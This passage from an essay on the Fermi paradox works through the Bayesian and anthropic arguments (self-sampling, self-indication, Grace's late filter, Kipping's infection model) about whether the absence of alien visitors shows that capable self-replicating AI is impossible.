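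The update is limited because *s* can never be smaller than *q*, the chance that we had no predecessors. With *q* at 0.5, the result cannot exceed 9.5 per cent, even if every civilisation that existed was certain to fill the Galaxy. The earlier section on whether anyone arose in time gave rough values of *q* from 1 to 44 per cent. With *r* at zero, these give results from 84 per cent down to 11 per cent. Any cause that restrained every civilisation would raise *r* and shrink the update further.

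The possibility of unnoticed scouts weakens the evidence from absence a little more. In the first example, suppose machines that reached Earth had a 30 per cent chance of going unnoticed. The chance of seeing none then rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and the result drops from about 8 to about 7 per cent. For machines that convert whole planets, the correction is practically zero.

Direct evidence about AI affects the starting probability *p*. The failure of supposed proofs that AI is impossible, the example of the human brain and the recent performance of AI systems all lower it. Pedro (2023), in *Non-informative priors vs. Fermi Paradox and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Bayesian reasoning always needs a starting probability and that no choice is best in every case. The table shows how much the result depends on *p*.

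| Starting probability that capable AI is impossible | Result if *s* = 0.6 | Result if *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 5% | 8% | 84% |
| 50% | 63% | 99% |

If somebody builds a capable AI, *p* becomes zero and the formula gives zero for any value of *s*, so the absence of aliens can no longer support the claim that such AI is impossible.

### Rival explanations gain as much

When we see no AI visitors, every hypothesis that predicted this with certainty becomes more probable by the same factor. In the first example, the overall chance of seeing no AI visitors is 0.62, so the factor is 1/0.62, or about 1.6. This raises the probability that capable self-replicating AI is impossible from 5 to 8 per cent, and the probability that nobody within reach arose before us from 50 to 81 per cent.

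The absence of visitors therefore cannot make impossible AI more probable than a rival explanation that also predicts the absence with certainty and was more probable to begin with. Lewis assumed that hostile AI could be built, and used the same absence to argue that it cannot be what stops most civilisations. He and Dougan explain the absence differently, and which of them is nearer the truth depends on how likely rare life and impossible AI were before the absence was taken into account.

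The absence of visitors could also mean that capable AI is possible but extremely difficult. For example, someone might give a 5 per cent chance to capable AI being impossible, 20 per cent to its being so difficult that nobody within reach has managed it, and 75 per cent to its being easy enough for an ordinary civilisation. If the absence of visitors has only a 1 per cent chance when AI is that easy, the updated probabilities are 19 per cent for impossibility, 78 per cent for extreme difficulty and 3 per cent for easy AI. The absence nearly rules out easy AI, but extreme difficulty remains four times as probable as impossibility. Only evidence about AI itself could distinguish between those two explanations.

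### Observers who could not have found anything else

The calculation so far assumes that we could have found machines if they had come. That assumption may be wrong if the machines convert whole planets, because we would never have evolved on a planet they had reached early.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find the same problem in an opposing argument, made by several writers, that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it before long. They ask us to suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every civilisation that evolved would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. Evolution's success on Earth therefore shows that intelligence is possible, but on its own it may be little evidence of how hard intelligence was to produce. They conclude that the evolutionary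 record does rule out many particular ways intelligence might be very hard to evolve, so the argument keeps some force.

If arriving machines prevent observers from evolving, observers can evolve only on planets the machines have not reached. The absence of machines on Earth therefore doesn't show that they are rare elsewhere. Even if they had taken 99 of every 100 planets in a galaxy, the inhabitants of the hundredth would see what we see. The forum discussion *AGI Fermi Paradox* contains an extreme version of this argument, in which AI kills everyone wherever it develops, and only people in other branches of quantum reality are left to wonder about it.

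This selection effect applies to machines that convert planets. We are surer of their absence than of any other part of the observation, but anyone able to look for them may have been bound to find none. The effect does not apply to a scout that leaves local life alone, since we could have evolved alongside one and found it.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for a selection effect like this. Two rules dominate the argument.

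- The self-sampling assumption: reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, meaning the group of observers you count yourself among.
- The self-indication assumption: reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers. A possible world then gains weight in proportion to the number of observers like you that it contains.

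Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* introduces the second rule with a thought experiment by John Leslie and Nick Bostrom that shows how the two rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms and haven't yet seen its number. Self-sampling leaves the odds even, because somebody would have woken up either way. Self-indication makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because there are a hundred times as many people you could be if the coin landed tails.

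Suppose two universes each have a million planets that would produce observers like us if left alone. In one, capable AI is impossible, and all million planets produce observers. In the other, it is possible, and machines colonise 99 per cent of the planets before anyone evolves there, which leaves 10,000 with observers. In both universes, all these observers live on uncolonised planets.

Under self-sampling, an observer picked at random from either universe is certain to find no machines. The absence of converting machines is therefore no evidence about AI, and a 5 per cent probability that capable AI is impossible stays at 5 per cent. Under self-indication, the first universe gets a hundred times as much weight because it contains a hundred times as many observers. The probability then rises to 84 per cent, the same as with *s* = 0.01 when the calculation ignored selection.

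### Who counts as an observer

That result for self-sampling depends on leaving the machines out of the reference class. Suppose instead that they are conscious and that the reference class should include all conscious beings. If each of the 990,000 colonised planets holds as many machine minds as an uncolonised one holds people, only 1 per cent of observers in the second universe live on an uncolonised planet. Finding ourselves on one would be surprising in the second universe but certain in the first, so self-sampling now also gives 84 per cent.

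Self-sampling over all conscious beings supports Dougan's conclusion better than his own argument does. Suppose that capable machines exist and have taken 99 per cent of the planets. We would then be among an unusual 1 per cent of observers if the machines are conscious, but typical if they are not. Self-sampling therefore favours unconscious machines by a hundred to one, without assuming that an unconscious machine would stop working.

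This argument relies on the self-sampling rule, which many people reject. The same reasoning leads to the doomsday argument, which infers from the number of humans born so far that there will probably not be vastly more, since otherwise we would be unusually early. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, which defends self-indication, argues that anyone who rejects it has to accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions as well. The self-sampling rule also doesn't specify whether the class of observers should include machines, all conscious animals or only people who wonder about aliens. Self-indication is less sensitive to this choice because it counts only observers in our own position. In the example, there are 10,000 inhabited planets like ours whether or not the machines are conscious, so self-indication provides no evidence about machine consciousness.

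### Kipping's finely tuned universe

Kipping applies both rules to his model of galaxies that self-spreading technology has "infected". If we take into account only that we exist in an uninfected place, he finds that self-sampling gives little leverage on how much of the universe is infected, as long as somebody is left to observe it. For self-indication, he assumes that observers arise in proportion to the spawn rate *λ*, the rate at which infections start. The number of observers who exist now is then proportional to

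*λ* × exp(−*kλ*)

where *k* depends on the speed of the spread and the time available. The first factor stands for how often observers arise, and the second is the share of galaxies still uninfected. A low spawn rate gives few observers because hardly anyone evolves, and a high one gives few because the machines have taken nearly everything. The number peaks when *kλ* is 1, with about 63 per cent of galaxies infected.

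This calculation holds the present date fixed. Kipping also tries counting moments of experience over time, which would favour universes that fill faster. In a simple matter-only model of the universe's expansion, quadrupling the spawn rate halves the time until half the galaxies are infected, so the total number of observers' moments roughly doubles. He stresses that this is only a scaling argument, because a proper count would need the lifetimes of stars and the future rate of star formation.

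A universe is near the tipping point only if its spawn rate falls in a narrow range, which Kipping treats as a fine-tuning problem. He puts the rate compatible with our existence at around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years. He compares it with the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than its natural quantum value. In 1987, Steven Weinberg successfully predicted the constant by requiring that observers could exist. If many universes exist with different values, observers will find themselves only in those whose values allow observers to exist, however rare those are.

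Kipping concedes that the spawn rate results from chemistry, evolution and engineering rather than being a constant of nature, which makes its value much less mysterious. A product of several uncertain factors can easily be as small as 10⁻²⁰, and a very rare origin of life could make it that small on its own. If capable AI is impossible, the rate at which AI probes start to spread is exactly zero, and no fine-tuning is needed. Kipping and a colleague had earlier argued that the universe is probably either crowded or nearly empty, because the states in between cover such a small range. He does not think this argument carries over directly, because here a crowded universe would be full of machines and have nobody like us in it.

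He also uses self-indication to argue against the idea that infections never happen. Without infections, self-indication favours a universe crowded with civilisations, which seems to conflict with the silence of the sky. Something must therefore limit the number of observers, and infection would do so, though he cautions that other mechanisms might too. This argument would count against the idea that AI is impossible, but only if the silence really rules out a crowded universe, and radio searches have covered far too little to establish that. If one star in a million has at some time had a civilisation that soon fell silent, astronomers could easily have missed them all. Such a universe would contain far more observers than one whose civilisations were rare enough for expanding machines to have spared a third of it.

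### Grace's argument for late filters

Katja Grace's argument explains why self-indication favours that quiet, crowded universe. If *d* is the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and *e* is the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand, then the empty sky implies that *d* × *e* is very small, but we can't tell from it which of the two is small. Worlds with a large *d* contain more observers at our stage, so self-indication makes them more probable. In these worlds *e* must be tiny, so most of the Great Filter is still ahead of us.

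The shift can be very large. In Xu's example, *d* × *e* is about 10⁻¹⁰ and *d* is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. The chance that *d* is above a tenth starts at 10 per cent. Self-indication gives each order of magnitude ten times the weight of the one below, which raises that chance to 90 per cent. If *d* is above a tenth, at most about one civilisation in a billion ever expands.

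If capable self-replicating AI is impossible, and this stops all expansion, it would be one such late filter. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates that civilisations on about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have reached us by now at 80 per cent of the speed of light. If most civilisations expand, no more than roughly one planet in 10¹⁶ can have produced one, because otherwise somebody would probably be here. If none can expand, nearly every planet might have produced one. On those figures, self-indication could favour a universe without expansion by a factor of about 10¹⁶, which would raise even a one-in-a-trillion prior probability that expansion is impossible to near certainty.

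That is as much a reason to distrust the rule as to believe the result. The philosopher in Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment reasons the same way, perhaps mistakenly. Two physical theories are equally well supported, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with their experiment, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. It seems wrong to settle a question in physics this way, and no better to settle one in engineering, such as whether capable self-replicating AI is possible.

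*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* sets aside worlds where expansion is extremely unlikely, because humans could do little to affect the future there. In the remaining worlds, self-indication implies that others will have colonised about 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time anything from Earth arrives. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* similarly finds that many expanding civilisations are very likely under self-indication, while self-sampling over observers in intelligent civilisations gives more weight to our being alone. Someone who already accepts that expansion is possible can therefore use self-indication to infer that alien machines are on their way.

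Robin Hanson was an early supporter of Grace's argument. He already favoured self-indication, and in *Very Bad News*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepted that it implied doom. *SIA won't doom you* is by someone who first agreed with Grace and then changed his mind. He objects that her argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and the strength of an empty sky as evidence about the filter depends on how long civilisations have had to fill it. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), tested three rules and found that all of them could raise the estimated risk of extinction, though self-sampling did not do so for every choice of parameters. Her summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, explains that self-sampling shifts only the parts of the filter that lie between stages of development within the reference class.

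Xu objects that the argument leaves out simulated observers. A civilisation that had filled many galaxies could simulate people in our situation, and might create a trillion times as many of them per galaxy as would ever evolve. Self-indication then favours a universe with expansion and simulations over Grace's by a trillion to one, and suggests that we are probably in a simulation. Xu does not endorse self-indication, but argues that anyone who uses it to infer late filters should accept these conclusions too.

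Including simulated people reverses the conclusion about whether AI is possible. They are observers only if a computer can produce a conscious mind, so if machines can never be conscious, there are no simulated observers, and self-indication gives that hypothesis almost no weight. Self-indication therefore counts strongly against Dougan, unless there is a separate reason to exclude simulations. The rule makes it almost certain that AI is impossible if simulations are left out, and almost certain that machines can be conscious if they are included, so it is a poor guide to either question.

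Another option is to let such counting affect decisions but not beliefs. The *Quantifying* post favours this approach, called anthropic decision theory, in which an observer updates only on the fact that at least one copy of them exists. The number of copies still affects how much a decision matters, because every copy makes the same one. In the example of the million planets, the probability that capable AI is impossible would stay at 5 per cent.

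### Whether impossible AI would be enough

All these calculations concern the absence of AI visitors. Hart's Fact A also covers the absence of living settlers, so the impossibility of AI would make Fact A certain only if it also prevented living beings from settling on Earth.

Let *w* be the chance that no living settlers reached Earth although civilisations arose within reach. If capable AI is impossible, the chance that nobody is here is

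*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*

If it is possible, both machines and settlers must have failed to come. Treating the two failures as independent, the chance is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*rw*

The case most favourable to the inference has *q* at 0.01, *r* at zero and a starting probability of 5 per cent. If settlers could never have come, *w* is 1 and the result is again 84 per cent. The result falls to about 36 per cent if settlers had a 90 per cent chance of coming, and to less than 10 per cent if they had a 99 per cent chance. In the milder case, with *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.2, a 90 per cent chance of settlers cuts the result from about 8 per cent to just over 5, so the absence of visitors hardly changes the starting probability.

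Keeping *w* high requires a second explanation, such as very slow population growth or a shortage of habitable worlds. Dougan proposes depopulation, which would have to happen everywhere. He considers a recovery in birth rates possible but sees no evidence for it, and points out that no advanced economy has reversed its decline. But a population can shrink overall while a minority within it grows. Dougan's projected population eventually shrinks by about 1.5 per cent a year. If one person in a thousand belonged to a community that grew by 1 per cent a year and whose children stayed in it, that community would be the majority in under 300 years. Depopulation could therefore hold back settlers only if no such community lasted on any planet.

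Depopulation and the impossibility of AI are also less likely to both be universally true than either is alone. If they were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 400. If no civilisation came before ours, that alone would explain why neither settlers nor machines have arrived.

The explanation has another gap if only human-level or conscious AI is impossible, because a simpler replicator might still have spread. The gap closes if no machine can run a replicating mission, but none of the arguments against human-level AI establishes so broad a claim. Because the broader claim rules out more, it should also be given a lower probability before the absence of probes is considered.

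Life can also spread without settlers or intelligent machines. A reader of Centauri Dreams points out that life reproduces itself "whether self-reproducing machines can be built or not", and imagines a probe that leaves living samples on suitable worlds until its supply runs out. The makers would have to build every probe themselves, so they could probably seed only a limited region. Another reader wonders whether life on Earth began this way. If it did, Fact A would still hold, because microbes are not intelligent beings. The absence of visitors is therefore not evidence against seeding, and it gives no evidence about whether the makers could build capable AI.
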